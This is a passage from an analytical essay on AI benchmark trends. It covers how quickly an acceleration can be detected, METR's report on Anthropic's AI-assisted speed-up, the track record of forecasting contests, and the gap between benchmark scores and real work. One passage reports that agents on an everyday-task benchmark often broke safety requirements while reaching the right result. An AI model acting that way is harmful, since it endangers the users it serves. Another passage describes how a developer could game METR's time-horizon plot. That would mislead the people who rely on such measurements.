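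| Time since the change | If progress doubles in speed | If it becomes 1.3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| 6 months | 5.4 | 1.6 |
| 12 months | 15 | 4.6 |

A doubling of speed becomes visible after about three months, while a 30 percent speed-up takes more than half a year. These times are optimistic because we assumed that the forecaster knows when the change happened. If the errors were twice as large, all the values in the table would halve.

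Ho and colleagues, who developed the method behind the ECI, tested detection on simulated data. They simulated models and benchmarks over several years, made progress speed up at a chosen date, and had their program search for that date. With moderate noise, the program detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months if the speed-up applied to all models. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the normal level to four times the normal level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average.

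The program also often found accelerations that weren't there. When Ho and colleagues simulated steady progress, it found an acceleration in 38 percent of cases on average, and in 14 to 54 percent depending on the noise and the length of the data. One reason is that a program searching dozens of dates for the best one has many chances to find a short run of lucky scores. The risk is especially high at the end of the series, where a single strong model can tilt the whole second line.

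An alarm is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20 percent chance that progress has doubled in speed this year, and the test detects a real doubling 90 percent of the time. If the test also gives a false alarm in 38 percent of cases without a doubling, an alarm raises the forecaster's probability to only 37 percent. Ho and colleagues recommend using their test to decide when to investigate further, and they describe the method as fairly ad hoc.

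### The speed-up of 2024

On real data, the test put a change of slope in April 2024. The frontier had been rising by 0.352 units a year and then rose by 0.689, or about 8 and 16 points a year on the present ECI scale. The new rate was 1.95 times the old one, just short of the factor of 2 that Ho and colleagues required to count a change as an acceleration, so by their rule they hadn't detected one.

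Other evidence makes a real speed-up likely. METR had noticed signs of one in its time horizons, although *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, points out that METR's first report had only six data points for the faster period. METR published that report in March 2025, about a year after the change, and its larger task suite confirmed the faster trend in January 2026. People therefore needed one to two years to be confident of the kind of change that a program could find in three months of simulated data, but the ECI didn't exist yet, and the simulation assumed that test results were available immediately.

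The date is puzzling because most people attribute the speed-up to reasoning models, and OpenAI released the first one in September 2024. One possible explanation is that scores jumped when reasoning models appeared and then rose faster than before. A fit that forces the two lines to meet can't include a jump, so it moves the bend to an earlier date. With slopes of 8 and 16 points a year, a jump of about 3 points in September would move the bend back to April.

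Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports this explanation. The study compared eight kinds of curve, including a straight line, a line with a bend, and a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the early part of the data, checked its predictions for the next six months, and repeated this with a little more data each time. This is a better test than choosing the curve that best fits all the data, because a very flexible curve can fit past data well and still predict badly.

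Separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions on the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted the results nearly as well, so Epoch AI doesn't claim to know the exact rate. The ECI includes some of the same mathematics tests as the index, so the agreement between the three measures is weaker evidence than three independent results would be.

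A single straight line best predicted the fourth measure, which is based on WeirdML's machine-learning tasks. Models get only five attempts at each task and can't use outside tools, and companies haven't focused their training on such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a speed-up. But the contrast fits the simple explanation that progress sped up mainly where a computer can check the answers and companies can use reinforcement learning.

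### METR's investigation of Anthropic

A second speed-up may have begun in late 2025. The strongest evidence is from METR's 5 November 2026 report on Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October, METR's staff examined the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to METR's summary, which Zvi reproduces at length, the data included test scores for unreleased models, training compute, records of algorithmic improvements, and spending on AI agents.

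The main public evidence is the 1.9-fold speed-up since October 2025 on Anthropic's own version of the ECI (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that the company made as much benchmark progress in a year as "between October 2023 and October 2025". Taking the other evidence into account as well, METR judges that speed on well-specified tasks has doubled, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. NDTV adds that METR's team disagreed about some of this.

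METR says the estimate may be too high because the index consists of tasks that are easy to check, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. METR also says it may be too low, because some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months and because the index has sometimes understated how much models' practical effects grew.

Infobae reports that METR attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. If progress would otherwise have stayed at its old rate, the acceleration adds 0.9 times that rate, of which 0.72 comes from AI use and 0.18 from other causes. Without AI assistance, Anthropic would then be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR says the 80 percent estimate is very uncertain.

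Part of the case is that, as Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the speed-up began around the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) But research takes time to reach a finished model, so if Claude first became very useful in October 2025, it could hardly have caused faster progress that month. METR allows for this delay by saying that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since.

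Employees' own estimates are much higher but not very informative. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered these quick polls very weak evidence. Writing code faster also doesn't necessarily shorten the wait for experiments to finish.

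Some researchers named other causes. According to *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a set of comments on LessWrong, two of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the biggest factor. Another researcher preferred an explanation that Anthropic redacted and that the report labels only as a non-AI factor.

Anthropic's redactions are the main obstacle to judging the 80 percent figure, because they cover most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and might help other companies speed up. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own, but that it is hard to say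 exactly how much AI is speeding up the research. The companies METR assesses don't pay it, and it had no obvious reason to exaggerate, but outsiders still have to take the attribution to AI largely on trust.

### One step at Mythos or a steeper line

According to Rodriguez, the philosopher Toby Ord reads the public graph differently. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than Anthropic's earlier models, and larger runs usually bring a one-off gain. If we allow for such a gain at Mythos, the remaining line is only about 1.4 times as steep as before.

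By a rough calculation, the step would have to be worth about five months of progress at the old rate to raise the estimated speed-up from 1.4 to 1.9. This assumes that the models are spread evenly over the year from October 2025 and that Mythos arrived halfway through. If we then fit a bent line that can't include a step, a step worth *J* years of progress at the old rate adds about 1.1*J* to the estimated speed-up. A five-month step is plausible. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis written soon after Anthropic published its scores for Mythos Preview, found that the company had made at least half a year's normal progress in two months.

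In spring 2026, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell whether that was a break or the start of something longer. He argued that AI was making researchers more productive, but probably not by enough to explain Mythos. The critic Gary Marcus saw little to explain, and in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* he cited a chart by Naam on which Mythos was not far off the ECI's trend.

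The estimated speed-up depends on where the analyst puts the change and on whether the fit allows a step:

| Analysis of Anthropic's index | New speed relative to the old |
|---|---|
| *Over eight months of progress in two*, change at Opus 4.5 | 1.86 |
| The same analysis, change at Opus 4.6 | 4.28 |
| METR, change in October 2025, no step | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Ord, with a step at Mythos | about 1.4 |
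| dprkay, step and change of slope at Mythos | 1.63 |
| dprkay, change of slope ten weeks after an early Mythos | 1.69 |

The value of 4.28 comes from starting the new line just before the latest result, which leaves almost no data to fit. The four estimates from later data all show some acceleration, so Ord's objection reduces the speed-up without removing it. A step alone is unlikely because the internal models' results continued to rise faster than the old trend after Mythos. These models aren't entirely independent evidence, however. dprkay thinks two of them are early or later versions of models whose public versions are also on the graph.

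METR's defenders reply to Ord that METR never based its conclusion mainly on the graph. Rodriguez credits this point to the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris and adds that METR took the doubling more seriously because of evidence that was redacted by Anthropic. METR also repeated the analysis with other statistical methods and selections of benchmarks and models, and almost every version still showed a roughly twofold speed-up. But if all of those versions used a line without a step, they don't resolve Ord's objection. METR is confident that training compute didn't start growing faster, which counts against a simple version of his explanation. dprkay is unsure whether this rules out a step, because Mythos Preview could have been on the compute trend set by Opus 4.5 and 4.6, with Opus 4.7 and 4.8 well below it.

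Public data suggest a smaller change for the industry as a whole. On the ECI, the best score rose from 154 for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 to 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 a year later. This 20-point rise is 1.4 times Epoch AI's trend of 14 points a year since September 2024. The factor could be anywhere from 1.1 to 1.6 given the interval for Gemini 3 Pro's score, and the two scores come from different editions of the index. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic's speed-up also looks smaller when its models are compared with those of other companies. METR's possible explanations are that Anthropic was catching up or that its models had been less closely tuned to the tests.

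Scores from new models should settle part of this. Before October 2025, Anthropic's index was rising by about 15 points a year. If it is now rising 1.9 times as fast, it will gain 29 points in the next year, and if 1.4 times as fast, it will gain 21. After five months the two forecasts will be about 3 points apart, which is similar to the uncertainty in a single model's score. With several new models, outsiders could begin to tell which forecast is closer by spring 2027, if Anthropic publishes the scores.

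Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at which AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress, and the company's August risk report put the speed-up below a factor of 2. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes 2, so the index can't show whether the company has crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic declared the threshold met in a stock-market filing on 10 November, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model didn't meet the threshold, though with some uncertainty. Acting on expected models avoids the months of delay that statistical detection requires, but it makes the decision depend on internal forecasts that outsiders can't check.

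## How forecasts of benchmark scores have turned out

Since 2021, forecasters have published many predictions of what benchmark scores would be by fixed dates. Enough of these dates have passed to test the third premise of the argument from benchmark trends, that past progress indicates future progress. The results also show whether forecasters were too confident or too uncertain.

### Calibration and accuracy

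A forecast is accurate if it comes close to what happens. A forecaster is calibrated if the events they give a certain probability happen about that often. An 80 percent interval is a range that the forecaster thinks has an 80 percent chance of containing the result, so about eight in ten of these intervals should contain it. If someone gives ten of them on independent questions and only four contain the result, that person is almost certainly overconfident, because a calibrated forecaster would do this badly less than 1 percent of the time.

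The same person could still be fairly accurate. If their best guesses miss by 4 points on average but their intervals extend only 2.5 points either side, about four results in ten will fall inside. A colleague whose guesses miss by 10 points on average is less accurate, but would be well calibrated with intervals of 16 points either side. A government preparing for the fastest plausible progress might prefer the colleague's forecasts because it can trust their upper limits.

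Benchmark questions are good for checking calibration because each is settled by a number on a known date, usually within a year or two. But a forecasting contest rarely includes more than a handful of benchmarks, and the same few models tend to set the records on all of them. A forecaster who fails to foresee a new training method may be wrong about mathematics, programming and science questions for that one reason, so five related questions can amount to little more than one or two independent tests.

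### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks on 30 June of each of the next four years. Between 60 and 70 people took part through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. These were their forecasts for June 2022:

| Benchmark | Task | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
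| MATH | Competition mathematics problems | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exam questions | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising what happens in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Recognising images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Progress fell short of the forecast only on adversarial CIFAR-10, which measures robustness. The results for MATH and MMLU were outside the forecasters' 90 percent intervals. If the four questions were independent, calibrated forecasters would miss two or more about 5 percent of the time. If they always missed MATH and MMLU together, the figure would be about 11 percent. Two misses in four is a bad result, but on its own it is weak evidence of overconfidence.

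When the contest began, the best score on MATH was 6.9 percent, and the forecasters expected it to reach 21 percent in 2023, 31 percent in 2024 and 52 percent in 2025. Steinhardt had found the 2025 forecast surprisingly high, but models almost reached it three years early.

However, Google published the record-breaking result, from a model called Minerva, on the day of the deadline. If Google had waited a day, the best score would have been about 7 percent, and the forecast of 12.7 percent would have been slightly too high. The forecast for the following year would still have been much too low.

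The prizes were small, about $20 per person for each question, and Hypermind limited how wide a forecast could be. Steinhardt doubts that these conditions explain the error. He had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, about $2,500 for an unrestricted forecast of the 2026 MATH score. The 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast, so Samotsvety had given only about a one in four chance that the 2026 score would be higher.

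### The second year and a tournament of experts

Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023 and reviewed them in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023). The MATH record rose to 69.6 percent, at the 41st percentile of his forecast. OpenAI's GPT-4 set the MMLU record of 86.4 percent, at the 66th percentile. Both results were near the middle of what he expected. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better than he.

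Hypermind's forecasters had an extra month of information and could have read Steinhardt's reasoning, but the MMLU result was again far outside their range. In July 2022 their median forecast was 72.5 percent. Steinhardt had warned that this was too low, because combining the strengths of two existing models would already have given about 74 percent.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with strong forecasting records on other subjects, tried to persuade each other. Participants forecast the MATH and MMLU scores for 2024 and 2030. In the initial stage, superforecasters gave a 5 percent chance that the MATH score would be above 55 percent in 2024. Models passed that level before 2024 began. The superforecasters had missed Minerva's result, which came out close to the initial deadline, and they raised their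 forecasts in the final stage.

The 2024 questions were still open, so Steinhardt compared the final forecasts with Metaculus' August 2023 forecast, which drew on almost a year of extra data. The table shows the probability Metaculus gave to each result exceeding the group's 95th percentile. If the group were calibrated, results would exceed that percentile about 5 percent of the time.

| Group | MATH above its 95th percentile | MMLU above its 95th percentile |
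|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 25% | 50% |
| AI experts | 15% | 30% |

The experts did better, though both groups seem to have been overconfident. Steinhardt's median for MATH was 80.7 percent, close to the experts' 80, but his 95th percentile was 97.5 percent instead of 95, which reduced the chance of exceeding it to 7 percent. He attributes this to his practice with calibration. This comparison uses one forecast to judge others, so it is weaker than a comparison with actual results.

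Forecasters also need to know a question's exact rules. In August 2023, researchers reported 84.3 percent on MATH with a version of GPT-4 that could write and run programs. The contest's rules excluded calculators, on the grounds that a program can solve many of these problems by trying a thousand possible answers. Someone who overlooked that rule could have predicted AI progress correctly and still answered the question wrong. Secret results also complicate these contests. One participant in both contests knew GPT-4's MMLU score months before the public did and chose not to answer that question.

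### Forecasts for the end of 2025

Forecasts were much more accurate in a survey about year-end scores for 2025. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, recruited 421 respondents, mostly through its newsletter and social media. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses the answers. Some respondents also gave 80 percent intervals, and the last column shows how many of these intervals contained the result.

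| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result | Intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |

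Of the 684 intervals, 81 percent contained the result, which is almost perfect calibration. But they concerned only five results, so if OpenAI or Google had found a much better training method that year, hundreds of intervals could have missed at once.

The median forecast for FrontierMath was also close by luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, and the best score jumped from 2 to about 24 percent. The median was about 30 percent too low before the announcement and about 10 percent too high afterwards. When Epoch AI tested o3, the model scored only 18.7 percent, so respondents who started from OpenAI's figure used a higher baseline than the one Epoch AI would apply at the end of the year.

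Respondents expected scores on SWE-bench Verified to climb quickly through the steep part of the S-shaped curve and approach 90 percent, but scores fell short. This puzzled Epoch AI, which believed that only 5 to 10 percent of the problems were faulty. OpenAI's audit suggests a simpler explanation. Its count of faulty problems implies a ceiling of 83.6 percent, which is below the forecast.

The biggest underestimate was on Cybench. Some respondents expected the tasks to be hard and didn't extrapolate the existing trend. Others also considered what companies would disclose, and expected them to avoid publishing high cybersecurity scores, which might attract scrutiny.

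Even these results depended on which models and tasks were tested. The RE-Bench result came from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July, so by December the test was different from the one whose scores respondents had forecast.

Respondents who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than those who expected this later. The two groups were about equally accurate, and the small difference wasn't statistically significant. A good record of predicting next year's scores is therefore little help in deciding whom to believe about the 2030s. The AI Digest has repeated the survey for 2026, but the year-end answers can't be graded until the year is over.

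### Cotra's forecast and AI 2027

Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, predicted on 14 January 2026 that the longest 50 percent time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. She explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that she had added a few hours to what the trend since 2019 implied because recent progress might have been faster.

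By early March, she thought her forecast was much too low. METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a very wide interval. She put more weight on the results for individual tasks. Of the 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least once and four reliably. With ten months of progress still to come, she no longer believed that models would fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December. She now guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by then, if it could be measured.

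In September, GPT-6 Astra's horizon was about 40 hours, already at the 80th percentile of her original forecast. If the horizon keeps doubling every 88.6 days, it will reach about 100 hours by the end of December, or closer to 75 hours if the doubling time is 130.8 days.

Cotra's range was also too narrow. Her 80th percentile for the horizon was 2.7 times her 20th. For Opus 4.6, measurement error is so large that even someone who knew the model's true horizon would have needed a factor of about 3 to have a 60 percent chance of covering METR's estimate.

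AI 2027 erred in the other direction: early progress was somewhat slower than it predicted. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published this scenario in April 2025. It gives dates and quantities for a rapid rise to superhuman AI. An early outside check, *Checking in on AI-2027*, found that events predicted for August 2025 had essentially happened by the end of September. On these predictions, which were easy to verify, five months of predicted progress took six months, so progress ran at about 83 percent of the predicted pace.

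In February 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace its scenario had predicted. At that rate, an event predicted for two years after publication would take about three. The 65 percent is an average of very different quantities, including benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The speed-up of AI research due to AI itself was only 17 percent of what the project had predicted. One co-author replied that the 17 percent figure was arguably too harsh. The project had overestimated how much AI was helping at the start, because METR hadn't yet published its study in which AI tools slowed programmers down. The project's estimate of the speed-up in late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for early 2025.

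### Do trend lines beat judgement?

None of these contests scored a trend line alongside the forecasters, so we have to compare the two case by case. On Cotra's question, whether a trend line beat the forecast depends on which trend we use. If we start from Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours, the trend since 2019 gives about 14 hours for early September 2026, and the faster trend since 2024 gives about 46. Astra's measured horizon was about 40 hours, so the faster trend was clearly the best guide, and Cotra's forecast was only a little better than the slower trend.

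This comparison is slightly unfair to her, because METR published the 88.6-day doubling time two weeks after she made her forecast. But she had already noticed signs of a faster trend. The difficult part was deciding how much weight to give a few recent models, and a forecaster who uses a trend line has to decide that too. Astra's horizon is also a rounded figure from a new suite of tasks.

Trend lines are less useful for new benchmarks. In 2021, researchers had tested only a few models on MATH, all with low scores, so a trend line through those scores would probably have done no better than Hypermind's forecasters. On FrontierMath, Epoch AI's analyst had expected more than 50 percent by the end of 2025 and thought even 75 percent reasonable, partly because of simulations based on limited data. The survey median of 40 percent was far more accurate.

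A trend line would probably have improved the Cybench forecasts, since Epoch AI attributes part of the error to respondents who didn't use one. These examples suggest starting from a trend line when there are several years of results and the scores are far from the ceiling. With two or three results on a new test, a forecaster will learn more from how scores changed on other benchmarks at the same stage.

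### What the errors imply for the next forecast

A forecaster can respond to past errors by shifting the best guess, widening the range, or both, and the right choice depends on what caused the errors.

People who anchor start from the current score and adjust too little. A participant in Steinhardt's contest suspected that Hypermind encouraged this by showing the current values next to the questions. Since benchmark records can only rise, anchoring makes forecasts too low, and a wider range around the same guess wouldn't correct that. A better remedy is to start from the score the trend implies for the deadline and adjust from there.

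Forecasters should give wider ranges, especially upwards, because they can't tell in advance which year will bring a new training method. Suppose a forecaster in 2021 saw an 80 percent chance of ordinary progress on MATH, with a score between 8 and 18 percent, and a 20 percent chance of a new method that would raise the score to between 25 and 65 percent. If all scores within each range are equally likely, the median is about 14 percent, close to Hypermind's 12.7. But the 95th percentile is 55, so the actual score of 50.3 now falls inside the 90 percent interval. We chose these numbers with hindsight, but a forecaster in 2021 could have found some support for them in the results on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where the best score had risen from 7.3 to 49 percent within a year of the test's publication.

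Forecasts of FrontierMath scores made after o3 show the opposite danger. After a jump, people may expect progress to continue at that pace and raise their forecasts too much, as Epoch AI's author admits doing.

Forecast errors also depend on which benchmarks are chosen. Contest organisers prefer benchmarks with low scores, because nearly saturated ones leave little to predict. On low-scoring benchmarks, models often haven't yet reached the steep part of the S-shaped curve, so forecasters who extend the past gain in percentage points will usually guess too low. On the video and image tests in Steinhardt's contest, where forecasters expected scores above 70 percent, the error was at most 4 points. Forecasters should therefore raise their guesses for new, hard tests and allow for a ceiling below 100 percent on old ones. Low guesses on a few hard tests don't show that people underestimate every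 kind of AI progress, and the results for AI 2027 and adversarial CIFAR-10 are counterexamples.

When Steinhardt reviewed his own reasoning, he found that he had listed possible sources of improvement on MATH and assumed that only some would materialise, but most did. He had also forgotten that larger models would be trained on more data. He now recommends leaving room for "other" causes, which would raise the best guess and widen the range.

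### Revisions after METR's report

METR's November 2026 report on faster progress at Anthropic led many forecasters to change their dates. The AI Futures Project's revision is the most detailed. It forecasts two milestones, an automated coder and a superhuman AI researcher. A company with an automated coder would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. A superhuman AI researcher meets the same test for the company's whole research staff.

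| Date | Revision |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | A new model puts full automation of coding 3 to 5 years later than the group's earlier model |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier dates |
| November 2026 | All the authors expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027; Lifland's median had been about 2030 |

The first revision is from *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) and the second from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, the AI Futures Project wrote that it felt somewhat more confident because its modelling and evidence had improved. Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues announced the largest revision of the year in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026).

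Kokotajlo and his colleagues estimate that AI is now speeding up AI progress to 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive, gave this less than a 4 percent chance of happening by November. They calculate that the speed-up is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Nine months earlier, they had judged it to be far behind.

The new dates come from several methods, only some of which use benchmark data:

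| Method | Main evidence | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Extend AI's skill at choosing research directions in a straight line | Recent pace of progress | July or September 2027 |
| Extend AI's boost to staff productivity | Employees' own reports | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that AI automates | Anthropic's own ratings | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing boost per point of the ECI | Benchmark index, with or without employees' reports | July or December 2027 |
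| Keep only the runs of the group's model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The figure of 1.7 matches METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic if about 80 percent of the acceleration is attributed to AI. The 1.9 estimate comes from benchmark data, but the 80 percent share is a judgement.

The estimated speed-up depends heavily on how the benchmark results are analyzed. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and is 1.4 when models from all developers are included. An estimate of 1.4, with the same 80 percent, would mean AI is speeding up progress by a factor of only about 1.3. According to Zvi, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, so this would call for a much smaller revision.

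Keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate also treats an uncertain number as known. Suppose a forecaster gave a 4 percent chance to a speed-up of 1.7 or more, and thinks a report like METR's is ten times as likely if the speed-up is that large than if it is smaller. After reading the report, the forecaster should raise the 4 percent to 29 percent. To raise it to 50 percent, the report would have to be 24 times as likely. Lifland and colleagues could discount the 4 percent, which came from their August model, on the grounds that the model was evidently wrong, but the same reasoning would apply to the model's date of February 2027. They are investigating what went wrong but have reached no firm conclusion.

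Other forecasters' views range from alarm to doubt. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who sees a "reasonable chance" of a catastrophe within six months. It also quotes a sceptic who thinks the report leaves out too much, and Cotra, who wants far more and better concrete evidence. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

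Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent and worries that some people are overreacting. He also thinks many of the revisions should have come months earlier. In September, Anthropic had already put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, and companies had been describing rapid internal progress for some time.

His complaint suggests another way to test a forecaster. If people can predict which way they will revise, they should revise now, so a good forecaster's changes should be about equally likely to go in either direction. In 2025 the AI Futures Project moved its dates later, and in 2026 it moved them earlier three times. Three changes in the same direction could easily be chance, but they could also have happened because the group had given too little weight to the faster trend since 2024.

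It will soon be possible to check the new forecasts, since all the forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. Grading them will be harder than grading a forecast of a MATH score, because there is no answer key for whether a company would rather keep its AI than its human researchers. Outsiders may have to rely on the company to tell them.

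## What benchmark progress says about work outside the test

The fourth premise of the argument from benchmark trends is that progress on a benchmark indicates what happens outside the test. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the later version of METR's time-horizon paper, says in its opening that the real-world meaning of benchmark scores is unclear. Since then, researchers have timed programmers at their normal work, asked software maintainers to review AI-written code, and published success rates from inside an AI company.

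### How benchmark tasks differ from ordinary work

Most benchmark tasks are verifiable, meaning a tester can check success quickly and automatically. The newsletter Understanding AI adds that they are well defined and self-contained. Suppose a benchmark task is to make a web page load in under a second. The tester gives the agent the code, and a script times the page. At a real company, a manager might say only that customers are complaining. Before starting the repair, which is the only part of the job the benchmark covers, an employee has to find out which page the customers mean, ask whether a colleague is already rewriting it, and decide whether the repair is worth a week of work.

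METR concedes that automatic scoring leaves little room for value judgements and that few of its tasks require careful use of a limited resource. Witkin quotes the list that includes these concessions to argue against METR.

Training favours tasks that can be checked automatically, as benchmarks do, because reinforcement learning depends on such checks. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* describes an extreme case. METR publishes descriptions of its HCAST tasks, and many of the medium-length ones come from cybersecurity contests. A company that trained its model on such contests could raise the model's measured time horizon without improving it much at anything else.

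The choice of tasks can also make progress look faster than it is. METR (2026) says that it and most other benchmark developers mostly make tasks that models can't do yet but may manage in one or two years. Ordinary work also includes tasks on which models will make little progress in that time. METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software tasks, partly because models perceive images poorly.

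Evidence of how AI performs outside tests can be scarce, as it is in medicine. According to R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index*, a review of more than 500 studies of clinical AI found that nearly half relied on exam-style questions and only 5 percent used real clinical data.

### Bottlenecks and thresholds

A model can improve greatly at verifiable tasks and still help only moderately with a job. Suppose a researcher spends 24 hours a week writing code and 16 hours choosing experiments and discussing results. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the week's work takes 18.4 hours instead of 40, so the researcher is 2.2 times as productive. If it makes the coding a hundred times as fast, the researcher is still only 2.5 times as productive. OpenAI expects this pattern in its own research, with the tasks that are hardest to automate taking up a growing share of people's effort.

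Usefulness can also rise abruptly, because people stop checking work once it is reliable enough. Suppose a task takes a person an hour. Giving it to an agent takes 5 minutes, and checking the result takes another 15. If the person finds a mistake, they redo the task themselves. A mistake that nobody catches costs ten hours. The next table assumes that the person always chooses the quickest method:

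| Agent's success rate | 25% | 50% | 90% | 97% | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best method | Do it by hand | Check | Check | Check | Don't check | Don't check |
| Tasks finished in an 8-hour day | 8 | 10 | 18 | 22 | 44 | 86 |

Going from 25 to 50 percent is a large gain on a benchmark but hardly changes the person's output, while going from 97 to 99.9 percent would barely show on the benchmark but almost quadruples that output. This is why Marcus objects to charts based on 50 percent success.

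Current agents seem to fall well short of that reliability on everyday tasks. ShellBench tests them on personal errands involving emails, calendars and receipts, and runs each task three times under identical conditions. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, which retells a TechCrunch report, says the best model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all three runs on fewer than half of the tasks. About 10 percent of the attempts that generally produced the right result still broke a safety requirement, so a test that checked only the result would have passed them.

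Checking can be a burden even in mathematics. OpenAI released a large set of AI-written mathematical results on 6 October 2026. A day later it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

### Trials with experienced developers

The best-known test of AI's usefulness is a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks they needed to do on projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* recounts that AI instead slowed them down by 19 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 2 to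 39 percent. After the trial, they still believed that AI had cut their time by about 20 percent.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet already had a time horizon of about an hour, so a forecaster could reasonably have expected it to help. But people who have worked on a program for years can often make a change faster than they can explain it to an agent and correct the result. The trial therefore didn't show that AI slows down beginners, or experts working on unfamiliar code. The tools it tested are also now more than a year and a half old.

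METR repeated the trial with newer tools and more developers. Returning participants took 18 percent less time with AI and new recruits took 4 percent less, although both intervals included zero. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models speed developers up materially, and by more than these estimates, but that the trial can no longer measure by how much.

The main problem was that some developers refused to take part, or kept certain jobs out of the study, because they didn't want to risk having to work without AI. Suppose AI halves the time for 40 out of 100 equally long jobs and makes no difference to the other 60. The true saving is 20 percent. If developers withhold 30 of the 40 jobs that AI speeds up, the measured saving is only about 7 percent.

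Many developers also had several agents working on different jobs at once. If three jobs run together and each takes two hours, the time per job is still two hours, but the developer finishes all three in that time. METR is now looking at other methods, including automated analysis of the records coding agents leave. Together, the two trials make it likely that within about a year AI went from slowing down experienced developers to helping them, but the size of the benefit is still unknown.

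### Would maintainers accept the code?

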